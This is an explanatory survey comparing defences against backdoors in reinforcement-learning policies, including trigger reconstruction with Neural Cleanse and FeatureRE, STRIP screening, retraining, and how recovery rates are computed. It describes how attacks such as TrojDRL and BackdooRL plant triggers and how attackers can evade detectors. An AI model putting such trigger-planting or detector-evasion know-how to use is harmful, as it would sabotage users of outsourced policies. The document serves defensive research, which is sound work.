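# Removing backdoors from reinforcement-learning policies: trigger reconstruction and retraining compared

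## Backdoored policies, triggers and the tests used to judge a repair

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated road, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Training produces a policy, here a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the policy during training. The policy behaves well until a particular signal, the trigger, appears, and then it acts as the attacker chose.

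The danger arises because many users do not train their own policies. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who outsources the training or downloads a finished policy. This user can check the program for suspicious branches but cannot find a backdoor in the network's parameters. Training a replacement from scratch would solve the problem, but many users cannot afford it, so researchers have looked for ways to repair existing policies.

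Some of these defences, including Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse, start with trigger reconstruction, which means estimating the unknown trigger from the policy or its recorded episodes. STRIP and Provable Defense work on the observation before the policy acts on it, and BehaviorGuard corrects the action afterwards. A defender can also train the policy further. Clean fine-tuning does this in an environment with no trigger, and direct retraining does it in an environment where the trigger appears, without estimating what the trigger is. Trigger-guided retraining also uses a reconstructed trigger. In several experiments, retraining with a rough estimate of the trigger left the policy worse off than direct retraining did.

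### A policy at work in Breakout

The usual model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

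In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The state includes the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks. The main actions are left, right and stay. Breaking a brick earns points, and missing the ball loses a life. The agent observes the screen image, and its policy π turns that image into action probabilities, such as 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. The agent then samples an action from these probabilities.

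The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Training usually maximises the discounted form,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. Result tables give the plain game score instead or, in games with a winner, the share of games won.

The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. With γ = 0.99, a one-point brick that will break 100 steps from now adds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to the value of the present state. Many training methods fit a second network, the value network, to estimate the value function. The value network matters for defence because it learns from the same training rewards that attackers typically tamper with to plant a backdoor.

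### What makes a policy backdoored

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a definition in two parts. Write π for a clean policy, π′ for the backdoored one, α for the behaviour the attacker wants, x for an ordinary observation and f(x) for the same observation with the trigger in it. Then

π′(·|x) ≈ π(·|x)  and  π′(·|f(x)) ≈ α(·|f(x)).

The dot stands for all the actions at once, so each half compares whole sets of action probabilities. The backdoored policy is close to a clean one on ordinary observations and close to the attacker's target on triggered ones.

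How close is close? Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, express the first half as a divergence that the attacker tries to make small, averaged over states without a trigger. Their example of such a measure is the KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q over actions is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a clean Breakout policy gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2. A backdoored policy that gives 0.7 and 0.3 on the same image has a divergence of about 0.03 from it. If the trigger changes those probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence rises to about 1.34. Searching for such jumps directly requires the clean policy, and a defender who had it could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. Several defences instead use the KL divergence to stop retraining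 from moving the policy far from its original behaviour on clean states.

The target α can be a single action or an entire policy. In Ma and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a single-action backdoor forces a sharp turn at a chosen moment, while a whole-policy backdoor sends the car to a hospital instead of a school, by any route. A single-action backdoor stops when the trigger disappears, but a whole-policy backdoor can persist if the network has some memory.

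Triggers differ too. A perturbation trigger is added to the observation, such as a patch of 3×3 pixels in a corner of the screen. It changes what the agent perceives but not the state of the game. An opponent-action trigger is a sequence of moves that another player makes, which does change the state of the game. Because the moves are spread over several steps, no single observation contains the whole trigger.

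### Why image-classifier defences carry over badly

Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, and several of the defences tested on policies come from that work. Unlike a classifier's output, a policy's action helps determine the input it receives next. If the trigger makes a Breakout agent move the wrong way for a fraction of a second, the ball may be out of reach by the time the trigger disappears, and even a policy with no backdoor could not return it from that position.

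A policy also comes with no list of correct actions to check it against, whereas the owner of a classifier can hold back some labelled pictures and compare each output with its label. In Breakout, left and right may be equally good while the ball is travelling upwards, and an odd-looking move may be part of a sound plan. The harm shows only in the return, after many steps, and the return is noisy. The unrepaired Breakout policy in Yu and colleagues' tests averaged 445.3 in the clean environment, with a standard deviation of 125.2.

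The nearest substitute for a held-out set of images is an environment that the attacker cannot tamper with. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *SHINE* that such an environment is much harder to get. For a self-driving car, the defender would need a simulator of real roads and traffic. This usually means hiring a specialist firm, and an attacker can also use the simulator once the firm releases it.

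Defences such as Neural Cleanse look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one particular class. A defender can treat each of an Atari agent's joystick actions as a class, but a simulated wrestler outputs continuous joint movements, so the method has no classes to enumerate.

### The three settings

Nearly all the defences have faced the same three attacks, one for agents that play alone, one for teams and one for opponents.

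TrojDRL (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) is a backdoor attack on policies for single-agent Atari games, and its trigger is a 3×3 pixel patch. In the targeted version the patch makes the policy take one action fixed in advance, and in the untargeted version it makes the policy take random actions. Yu and colleagues found that policies scoring 445.3 in Breakout without the patch scored 33.1 with it under the strongest targeted version and 212.5 under the untargeted one.

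MARNet, which Yanjiao Chen, Zhicong Zheng and Xueluan Gong published in 2022, applies the patch idea to cooperative teams. The tests use small battles from the strategy game StarCraft, in which each agent commands one unit, sees only part of the field, and shares a team reward. The agents train together with information about the whole battle, then act separately on what each can observe. The defenders' tests cover teams trained with either the QMIX or the COMA algorithm.

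QMIX gives each agent its own function for scoring possible actions, and a mixing network combines those scores into one team value. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *BLAST* that the team value must never fall when one agent's score rises (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0), so each agent can pick its own best action and the joint choice is still the best for the team.

COMA trains a separate policy network for each agent using one central critic, a value network that takes in the state of the whole battle. It assigns each agent credit by comparing the value of what the team did with the average value had that agent alone acted differently.

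The value function a defender needs is therefore split into parts in QMIX and kept in one place in COMA. In both cases, one member can make the whole team fail. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that the trigger cut the win rate of QMIX teams from 74.4% to 6.5% and of COMA teams from 93.0% to 1.3%.

BackdooRL, by Wang and colleagues, attacks policies that play two-player games between simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In Run to Goal, two players face each other and the first to reach the far line wins. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a player wins by touching the opponent and staying upright after the opponent falls, but a fall before any contact is a tie. The trigger is an opponent that stands still for a few steps. It activates the backdoor in the victim, whose network has a memory, and the victim then tries to lose as quickly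 as it can.

| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Ties with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo (humans) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

These figures, from Wang and colleagues, need careful reading. A healthy policy wins only about half its games against an equal, so a repair can't be expected to raise the win rate above about 50%. Win rates also don't distinguish ties from defeats. In Run to Goal with humanoid bodies, the triggered victim lost less often than the untriggered one, 20.8% of games against 52.2%, because most of its games ended with no winner.

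When the opponent's policy is held fixed, a two-player game becomes an ordinary single-agent process in which the opponent is part of the environment. Defenders rely on this to apply single-agent retraining to the MuJoCo games. As a result, a repaired policy has been shown to work only against the opponents it has played.

The range of tests is narrow but has begun to widen. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) introduces four environments for work on mitigation. It focuses on triggers that fit in with what an agent ordinarily observes, unlike a stray block of pixels, which stands out from the scene. Three of the environments, LavaWorld, Randomized LavaWorld and Colorful Memory, are grid-based tasks built on the MiniGrid library.

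### What the defender has to work with

The defences disagree about what a defender owns, and the disagreement often decides which of them a given user could run at all.

Chen and colleagues assume a defender who checks a policy before deployment. The defender has the policy's weights, its value network, a clean environment, and enough computing power to fine-tune a policy but not to train one from scratch. Access to the value network is the doubtful assumption, because a seller need not include it, and Chen and colleagues themselves consider an attacker who replaces the tampered value network with a harmless one.

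Yuan and colleagues do not assume that the defender has a clean environment. The agent is already at work in what they call the operating environment, which the attacker can also reach. The trigger may appear at any step, and the defender isn't told when, but does have recordings of episodes in which the agent failed. Yuan and colleagues call their approach postmortem because the attack must do some damage before the repair can begin. Twenty failed episodes, alongside 180 successful ones, were enough in their Pong experiments, though that many failures may be acceptable in a video game and unacceptable on a motorway.

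The defender in Yu and colleagues' work receives only the finished policy and cannot retrain it. However, their method also needs statistics on how the policy acts when no trigger is present, taken from clean runs or past logs, so someone has to know that those runs were clean. None of the three groups assumes that the defender knows the trigger or the attacker's chosen actions.

### Two scores, and the recovery rate

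A repaired policy needs two scores: its return in the clean environment, where no trigger appears, and its return in the poisoned environment, where the trigger appears in some or all steps. Either score alone can mislead, as Chen and colleagues' results on Breakout show. Their backdoored policies averaged 298 in the clean environment and 8.0 in the poisoned one. Clean fine-tuning raised the clean score to 317 but the poisoned score only to 10.6, so the policy would look healthy if judged by its clean score alone. Provable Defense, which projects each observation onto a subspace meant to exclude the trigger, raised the poisoned score to 140 but cut the clean score to 142, a large loss for an agent that may never encounter the trigger.

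Scores in Breakout and win rates in StarCraft do not share a scale, so Yu and colleagues convert the poisoned score into a normalised recovery rate:

recovery = (repaired − poisoned) / (clean − poisoned).

Here "poisoned" and "clean" are the unrepaired policy's scores in the two environments, and "repaired" is the score after the defence, with the trigger still appearing. For direct retraining in Breakout, the reported scores are 445.3 clean, 33.1 poisoned and 309.0 repaired. The backdoor lowered the score by 445.3 − 33.1 = 412.2 points and retraining recovered 309.0 − 33.1 = 275.9, so the recovery rate is 275.9 / 412.2, or 0.67. A rate of 0 would mean that the repair recovered none of the lost points, and 1 that the repaired policy does as well with the trigger present as the unrepaired policy did without it.

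The recovery rate exceeds 1 when the repaired policy outperforms the original, which sometimes happens because retraining is also extra training. It is negative when the repair makes the policy perform worse. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a COMA team won 96.3% of its games in the clean environment and 62.0% in the poisoned one. After retraining guided by the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed, it won 21.9% in the poisoned environment, a recovery rate of −1.17. Direct retraining, which uses no trigger estimate, instead raised the team's win rate there from 62.0% to 88.9%, a recovery rate of 0.78.

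The recovery rate leaves out what the repair did to the clean score. Provable Defense has a respectable recovery rate of 0.46 on the Breakout figures above, even though it halved the policy's clean score. The rate is also unreliable where the backdoor did modest damage. In Yu and colleagues' Sumo tests, the unrepaired policy won 33.0% of games in the clean environment and 15.9% in the poisoned one, a gap of 17.1 points. Over 1,000 games, chance typically shifts a win rate of that size by about 1.5 points, which moves the recovery rate by 0.09. An average over many tasks gives such a game the same weight as Breakout, where the gap is wide.

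### Scores do not travel between papers

Three papers that use the same family of attack report different scores for their unrepaired Breakout policies: 298 clean and 8.0 poisoned in Chen and colleagues; 22.3 clean and 16.4 poisoned in Yuan and colleagues; and 445.3 clean and 33.1 poisoned in Yu and colleagues.

Much of the difference comes from the tests. Chen and colleagues add the trigger to every state, whereas Yuan and colleagues show it at each step with a set probability, so their agent spends part of each episode undisturbed and loses only about a quarter of its score. Yuan and colleagues also stop every game after 2,000 steps, which limits how high a good player can score. Chen and colleagues' main results are for the untargeted attack, while those of the other two papers are for the targeted one. Chen and colleagues' error margins give the spread over five separately backdoored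 policies, while Yuan and colleagues' give the spread over three repeats of an experiment.

Even after normalising, the papers' own Breakout results can't be used to rank the two defences. BIRD has a recovery rate of 0.90 and SHINE has one of 2.06. SHINE's rate is so high largely because the trigger lowered the policy's score by only 5.9 points in that test, so a gain of 12.2 points is about twice the loss.

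A single paper that ran every defence on the same policies would solve this problem, and Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of BehaviorGuard with seven other methods has that form. However, its Atari scores for the older methods match rescaled scores from earlier papers suspiciously closely. Yuan and colleagues' clean Breakout scores after five different repairs were 21.82, 12.66, 22.57, 23.91 and 25.35. Multiplying these by 19.94, the ratio between the two papers' scores for the unrepaired policy, gives the five scores that Yu and colleagues print: 435.1, 252.5, 450.1, 476.8 and 505.5. The scores for Space Invaders and Pong follow the same pattern, as do those for BIRD and Provable Defense when compared with Chen and colleagues' table. All 21 clean-environment scores match to within rounding. Yuan and colleagues' figures also give the same recovery rate for direct retraining, 0.67.

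Yu and colleagues describe direct retraining as their own implementation, but newly trained networks would be unlikely to produce such exact ratios. These rows are most likely the 2023 and 2024 results converted to a new scale, so they should not count as a second, independent test of the older defences.

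## Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE: reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE reconstruct a trigger by repeatedly adjusting a change to ordinary inputs until the network gives one chosen output almost every time. If a suspiciously simple change is enough, the network probably has a backdoor. Researchers built both methods for image classifiers, and later papers adapted them to policies as baselines for new defences.

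### Neural Cleanse: the smallest change that reaches a class

Suppose a white square in the corner of a picture makes a traffic-sign classifier answer "stop", whatever the sign. Anyone can then turn every picture into "stop" by changing only the pixels of the square. Turning every picture into "yield", a class with no backdoor, takes a much bigger change, because it has to overcome everything that makes the other signs look different from a yield sign. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, use this gap to find the backdoor. If δᵢ is the smallest change that sends every input to class i, and T is a trigger for class t, then

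δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i.

The defender needs the network and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. A candidate trigger has two parts, a pattern Δ of pixel colours and a mask m that controls where the pattern goes. Applied to a picture x, it gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. Real triggers usually replace pixels completely, but a continuous mask lets gradient descent grow or shrink the mask in small steps.

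For each class yₜ, the defender then solves

minimise over m and Δ:  ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ|m|,  over the clean pictures x.

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives yₜ a low probability. The term |m| adds up the values in the mask, so it penalises large triggers. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the classifier still assigns more than 99% of the pictures to class yₜ. They run the search once for each class, which gives one mask per class.

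### A worked outlier calculation

The last step looks for a mask that is abnormally small compared with the rest. Neural Cleanse measures spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme values barely affect. The anomaly index of a mask is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as backdoored if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is on the small side.

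In an invented example, a ten-class network has mask sizes of 12, 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66, 70 and 76. The median is 59. The distances from it are 47, 11, 7, 4, 1, 1, 4, 7, 11 and 17, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 7. The mask of size 12 has an index of 47 / (1.4826 × 7) = 4.5, so the defender flags its class. The next smallest mask, 48, has an index of 1.1 and passes.

The calculation works only if most classes are clean, since the clean classes define what is normal. In a 43-class traffic-sign network, the test became unreliable once more than eight classes had their own backdoors. It also misses large triggers. On the same task, when the trigger was a square larger than 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 image, the reconstructed mask was about as large as those of the clean classes.

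### A trigger that works may not be the attacker's trigger

The method worked well on image classifiers. All six backdoored networks that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested had an anomaly index above 3, and all the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged some clean classes, including 23 of the 1,283 identities in a face-recognition network.

The reconstructed triggers sent more than 97.5% of pictures to the target class, slightly better than the real ones. They were not always good copies, though:

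| Network | Size of true trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger at least appeared in the right place. In the two Trojan networks, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, it appeared elsewhere and was between a sixth and an eleventh of the true size. Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatches. A network may never learn the exact shape of its trigger, and the penalty on mask size removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

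How much this matters depends on how the defender repairs the network. One method removes the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. In Trojan Square, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the true trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The other method, unlearning, trains the network once on a small sample in which a fifth of the examples carry the reconstructed trigger but keep their correct labels. This reduced the true trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks.

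This is only limited evidence that unlearning works with an inaccurate trigger. Training on clean pictures alone also removed most or all of the backdoor from the two networks with the worst reconstructions, leaving attack success rates of 10.9% and 0%. Unlearning also needs a correct label for every stamped picture, and a policy has no such labels.

### FeatureRE: looking for the trigger inside the network

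An attacker can use a trigger that alters nearly every pixel, for example by slightly warping the whole picture or changing its style. Neural Cleanse penalises large masks, which steers its search away from such triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* to handle these cases. FeatureRE constrains the network's internal features as well as its input.

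The method cuts the classifier in two, by default at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns a picture into a list of feature values a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns those values into a class. FeatureRE assumes that a trigger works regardless of what else is in the picture. If so, the features that carry the trigger should have nearly the same values in every triggered picture, while the other features vary with the content. Triggered pictures then lie close to a hyperplane in the space of features,

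H = {a : m⊙a = m⊙t},

where the mask m now selects features instead of pixels, t holds the values those features take, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

To check the assumption, Wang, Mei and colleagues used six attacks to plant backdoors in image classifiers. They picked the 3% of neurons that contributed most to each backdoor and plotted their activity. Most triggered pictures produced similar activity in those neurons, while clean pictures did not.

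The search itself solves

minimise over F and m:  ℓ(yₜ, B((1 − m)⊙a + m⊙t)),  where t is the average of m⊙A(F(x)),

subject to

‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁,  std(m⊙A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂,  ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃.

F is a second neural network that turns a clean picture into a triggered one. To compute the loss, the search replaces the selected features of a clean picture with t and measures how far B's output is from yₜ. The limit τ₁ keeps the triggered picture close to the original. The limit τ₂ keeps the selected features similar across pictures, which is the hyperplane assumption written as a constraint. The limit τ₃ restricts the size of the selection, by default to 5% of all features. Each round of the search updates F and then m, adding a penalty to the loss whenever a limit is exceeded.

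FeatureRE judges each class separately, flagging it if the overwritten features make the network assign more than 80% of inputs to that class. It repairs the network by reversing the sign of the selected features, without retraining.

With ten clean pictures per class, Wang, Mei and colleagues classified 93% of networks correctly on average. Reversing the features cut the average success rate of three attacks based on warping, filters or input-dependent triggers from 96.76% to 0.26%. An attacker who knew the method and trained the trigger's features to depend on the rest of the picture reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%. This also lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.3% to 87.4%, a drop that a buyer might notice.

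### Treating each action as a class

Atari games and StarCraft units each have a fixed set of actions, so a defender can run either method once per action. Chen and colleagues did this with Neural Cleanse. They recorded states and the policy's actions, reconstructed a trigger for every action, and looked for an outlier among the triggers. They measured each trigger's size by counting the changed pixels instead of summing the mask values.

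Yuan and colleagues adapted both methods but kept whichever reconstructed trigger changed the fewest pixels. This rule always produces a trigger, even from a clean policy, so the defender can use it to guide retraining but not to determine whether a backdoor exists. Both methods are also designed for clean inputs, but in their setting the defender has only the operating environment, whose states may already contain the trigger.

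The earliest test on a policy, in *TrojDRL*, gave mixed results. Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern close to the true 3×3 patch from a Breakout policy with a targeted backdoor, and a defender could reasonably have concluded from it that there was a trigger. On a policy with an untargeted backdoor, the method returned a different pattern for each of the game's four actions and did not recover the patch.

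Neural Cleanse fails on the untargeted patch because it looks for a change that produces one action more than 99% of the time. With the patch on screen, each of the four actions comes up about a quarter of the time, so the attacker's real trigger falls far short of that threshold for every action.

### Where actions stop behaving like classes

Having few actions also weakens the outlier calculation, because the result then depends heavily on how similar the clean actions' masks are in size. Suppose the four masks in Breakout have sizes 9, 42, 44 and 46, and the mask of size 9 is the real trigger. Its anomaly index is 11.5, an obvious outlier. If the other three masks instead have sizes 30, 44 and 60, the trigger is still less than a third of the size of the next mask, but its index falls to 1.3 and the policy is judged clean.

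A more basic problem is that, unlike labels, several actions can be equally good for the same input. In Breakout, while the ball is travelling upwards, a tiny change to the screen can switch the preferred action without doing any harm. The size of a mask therefore partly reflects how little the policy's choices matter. The 99% requirement limits this effect, because the mask must also work when the ball is about to drop past the paddle.

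Some clean policies take one action nearly all the time, such as keeping a car in its lane on a motorway. If a policy chooses "stay" in 950 of 1,000 recorded states, a trigger for "stay" has to change the action in only 40 more to reach 99%, so even a clean policy could produce an abnormally small mask. FeatureRE's 80% rule would be met without any trigger. A defender can avoid this by testing each trigger only on states where the policy would otherwise choose a different action, but here that leaves only 50 states. FeatureRE's accuracy on classifiers dropped when it had fewer than ten pictures per class, so rare actions could leave it short of data.

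This objection applies less to the published Atari tests, because the clean policies in *TrojDRL* almost always spread their choices over several actions. It would matter more for control tasks in which doing nothing is usually right.

A small change to the input can also redirect a clean policy that is working correctly. The ball in Breakout occupies only a few pixels, and a competent policy moves towards it. A pattern that paints a second ball near the left wall might make the policy go left in a large share of states. This pattern would be as small as many real triggers, but it would work because the policy had learned to follow the ball, as intended. FeatureRE faces the same risk, since features that represent "ball on the left" may well override most of the others. Small changes can fool image classifiers too, but the correct label rarely depends on an object a few pixels wide.

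Chen and colleagues tested whether trigger size helps identify backdoored policies by applying a size threshold to triggers from their own method, BIRD. They used ten policies per task, five clean and five backdoored, and reported the F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored policies caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The size threshold scored 0.571 in the Atari game Qbert, 0.347 on COMA teams and 0.263 in You Shall Not Pass. BIRD's measure, which is based on lost reward, scored 0.909, 1.000 and 0.667 respectively on the same triggers.

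Those size scores are oddly low. A threshold that flagged all ten policies would catch every backdoor, and half of its flags would be correct, giving an F1 of 0.667. Chen and colleagues describe their threshold as carefully tuned, but a threshold tuned for F1 could not have scored below 0.667. The comparison supports their view that size is a weak signal in policies, although it probably overstates how weak.

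For continuous actions, a defender would first have to create a finite list of actions to search. The humanoid bodies in the MuJoCo games have 17 action values, and dividing each into just three levels would give 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations. At the 14.6 seconds per class that Neural Cleanse needed for the YouTube faces, searching them all would take about 60 years. The ant bodies have eight action values and would take about 27 hours, although three levels per value would represent an ant's movements only crudely.

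Even a complete list of actions would help little against an opponent-action trigger, because both methods look for a change to a single observation. The opponent's body also has to obey the physics of the game, so an optimiser could make many changes to the observation that no opponent could produce. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested these methods on the two-player games.

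### How well they detect backdoors in policies

Chen and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with BIRD as detectors, again on five clean and five backdoored policies per task. Neural Cleanse did poorly in all six tasks where it could run (four Atari games and the QMIX and COMA teams). BIRD had a much higher F1 score in each, and in some it made no mistakes or almost none.

The Atari half of this comparison put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because the main results use the untargeted attack. Wang, Yao and colleagues did not design the method for a trigger that produces random outputs, and *TrojDRL* had already shown it failing on one. The scores are good evidence that a defender can't rely on Neural Cleanse without knowing the type of attack, but weaker evidence of how well it handles a backdoor that forces one fixed action.

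Guo and Huang (2026) fill that gap in *PolicyGuard* with targeted attacks on three Atari games, but they test whether a defence can tell at each step if the trigger is active. Neural Cleanse inspects whole networks, so they added a second stage based on a filter from the original Neural Cleanse paper. After reconstructing a trigger, the defender records which neurons it excites and treats any state that excites the same neurons as suspicious.

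Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neural Cleanse scored 0.694 in Pong, 0.743 in Breakout and 0.704 in Space Invaders, an average of 0.714. It was the weakest of the five methods tested on those games. A black-box version fell to 0.500 when the backdoor was hard-coded outside the policy network.

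So Neural Cleanse works somewhat when the attack suits it, but far too poorly to rely on. On image classifiers, the same kind of filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four networks with well-matched triggers, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Poor reconstructions probably explain part of the decline, since Yuan and colleagues measured low fidelity for Neural Cleanse on the same three games, despite the near-match in *TrojDRL*.

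The filter may also work poorly on policies. *TrojDRL* grouped a Breakout policy's internal activity for the target action and found that the clean states formed two separate groups, possibly because the policy arrives at that action in two different ways. The triggered states fell inside one of these groups. They separated only when *TrojDRL* used three groups, a choice that relied on knowing which states contained the trigger. A filter that looks for trigger-like activity could easily mistake one of the clean groups for the backdoor.

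FeatureRE has been tested less on policies than Neural Cleanse has. Yuan and colleagues used it to supply a trigger for retraining, not to decide whether a policy was backdoored, and they replaced its sign-reversal repair with their own retraining method. FeatureRE's triggers had much higher fidelity than those of Neural Cleanse. One plausible reason is that FeatureRE requires the selected features to agree across inputs, which should rule out changes that work for different reasons in different states.

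### What the search costs

Neural Cleanse took Yuan and colleagues an average of 12 hours to reconstruct a trigger on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, and FeatureRE took 15. The number of actions can't explain these times. Pong has only six actions, which would take Neural Cleanse less than 90 seconds at the speed it achieved on the YouTube faces. A defender therefore can't count on a quick search just because a game has few actions.

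SHINE's search for the trigger also took 12 hours, so the older methods save no time over SHINE, which was designed for policies. Retraining added about 5 hours whichever trigger the defender used. Direct retraining takes only those 5 hours and usually produced a better policy than retraining with a trigger from either older method.

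## STRIP and Provable Defense: screening or projecting the observation

A defender who cannot spare hours for a trigger search and retraining can leave the policy's weights unchanged and screen or filter its observations. STRIP tests each incoming observation and raises an alarm if the policy's response to it is suspiciously rigid. Provable Defense instead passes every observation through a fixed filter meant to remove the trigger and keep the rest. Both methods need clean observations, but they work without knowing what the trigger looks like.

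### How STRIP screens an observation

Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced STRIP in 2019 as a defence for image classifiers. If a picture of a horse is superimposed on a picture of a speed-limit sign, an ordinary classifier has low confidence in its output. But if the sign carries a trigger for the label "stop", a backdoored classifier outputs "stop" with high confidence whichever picture is superimposed, because the attacker trained it to let the trigger override everything else in the image.

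To screen an observation x, the defender superimposes N different clean observations on it, which gives the blends x₁, …, x_N. The policy computes action probabilities for each blend, and the defender averages their entropy:

H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₐ π(a|xₙ) log₂ π(a|xₙ).

Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability, and its maximum is log₂ K bits, when all K actions are equally likely. The defender computes H for many clean observations, picks a threshold that only a small share of these values fall below, and flags any incoming observation whose H is below it.

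Suppose a Breakout policy chooses between left, right and stay, and the defender uses three blends (a real test would use many more):

| | Clean observation | Triggered observation |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities on blend 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Probabilities on blend 2 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Probabilities on blend 3 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Average entropy | 1.48 bits | 0.28 bits |

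With a threshold of 0.8 bits, the defender would flag the triggered observation and let the clean one through.

The formula measures the policy's confidence on each blend, not whether it prefers the same action every time. Suppose a policy gave 0.96 to left on one blend, to right on the next and to stay on the third. Its average entropy would also be 0.28 bits, even though its choice depended entirely on the superimposed picture. STRIP relies on blending to make the policy less confident on clean observations, but a policy whose probabilities are always close to 0 or 1 may stay confident and cause false alarms. A defender could avoid this by averaging the probabilities over the blends before taking the entropy. That gives 1.58 bits for the policy in this example and still 0.28 for the triggered observation in the table.

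STRIP can also make the opposite error and miss a trigger. If TrojDRL's untargeted attack works by spreading the policy's probabilities evenly, a triggered observation may produce higher entropy than a clean one and pass as clean. The Atari tests below all use the targeted version, so they don't measure how often this happens.

### STRIP on Atari and StarCraft policies

Guo and Huang measured how well STRIP separates triggered steps from clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.879 in Pong, 0.904 in Breakout and 0.917 in Space Invaders. The average of 0.900 was the best of the five methods they ran on these games, ahead of 0.856 for their own PolicyGuard. However, STRIP had access to more information, since it uses the policy's action probabilities while PolicyGuard uses only the observation and the chosen action. STRIP was no better than guessing when the backdoor was hard-coded outside the network.

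A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms when an agent makes thousands of decisions. If the scores of clean and triggered steps follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches about 57% of triggered steps. In a game of 2,000 steps with the trigger present in 20, the detector would raise about 99 false alarms and catch about 11 triggered steps.

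Waiting for repeated flags should help. If errors at neighbouring steps were independent, requiring two flags within four steps would catch 78% of triggered stretches and cut the false-alarm rate to 1.4%. The real gain is probably smaller, because successive frames look almost the same and STRIP is likely to make the same mistake on each. The defender does have a little time to wait, since Guo and Huang observed that a triggered Atari policy usually fails only after at least seven consecutive bad steps.

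STRIP also doesn't specify what the agent should do after an alarm. The owner of a classifier can set a suspicious picture aside for a person to review, but a Breakout agent must act before the next frame. It could repeat its last action, stay still, or hand over to a simpler controller. Any of these might work for a trigger that appears briefly. If the trigger stays on screen for the whole game, a perfect detector flags every step, so the fallback determines every action.

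Yuan and colleagues adapted STRIP by treating each action as a class, and they reported the return rather than the detection rate. It's unclear what their agent did when STRIP flagged an observation. They list only Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE as sources of the triggers they used for retraining. Yet in their results table they describe all the policies as retrained, and they give STRIP a score for trigger fidelity although it reconstructs no trigger.

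STRIP worked fairly well in the poisoned environment, where it beat direct retraining in all three Atari games and on the QMIX team, though not on the COMA team. But it lowered most scores in clean play. The QMIX team's win rate fell from 99.6% to 87.5% and the COMA team's from 96.3% to 80.3%, while direct retraining left both almost unchanged. The Atari policies lost less. Pong fell from 0.680 to 0.612 and Space Invaders from 685.3 to 671.2, while Breakout rose slightly.

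Every alarm in clean play is false, so false alarms would explain the teams' losses if the agents gave up their chosen action after each one. False alarms may be more common in StarCraft because a unit there observes a list of numbers, such as distances and health, instead of a picture. Blending two Breakout screens produces an obvious double exposure, but the average of two such lists may describe an ordinary battle, to which the policy responds with confidence. QMIX agents also output scores for their actions instead of probabilities, so the entropy depends on how the defender converts the scores into probabilities.

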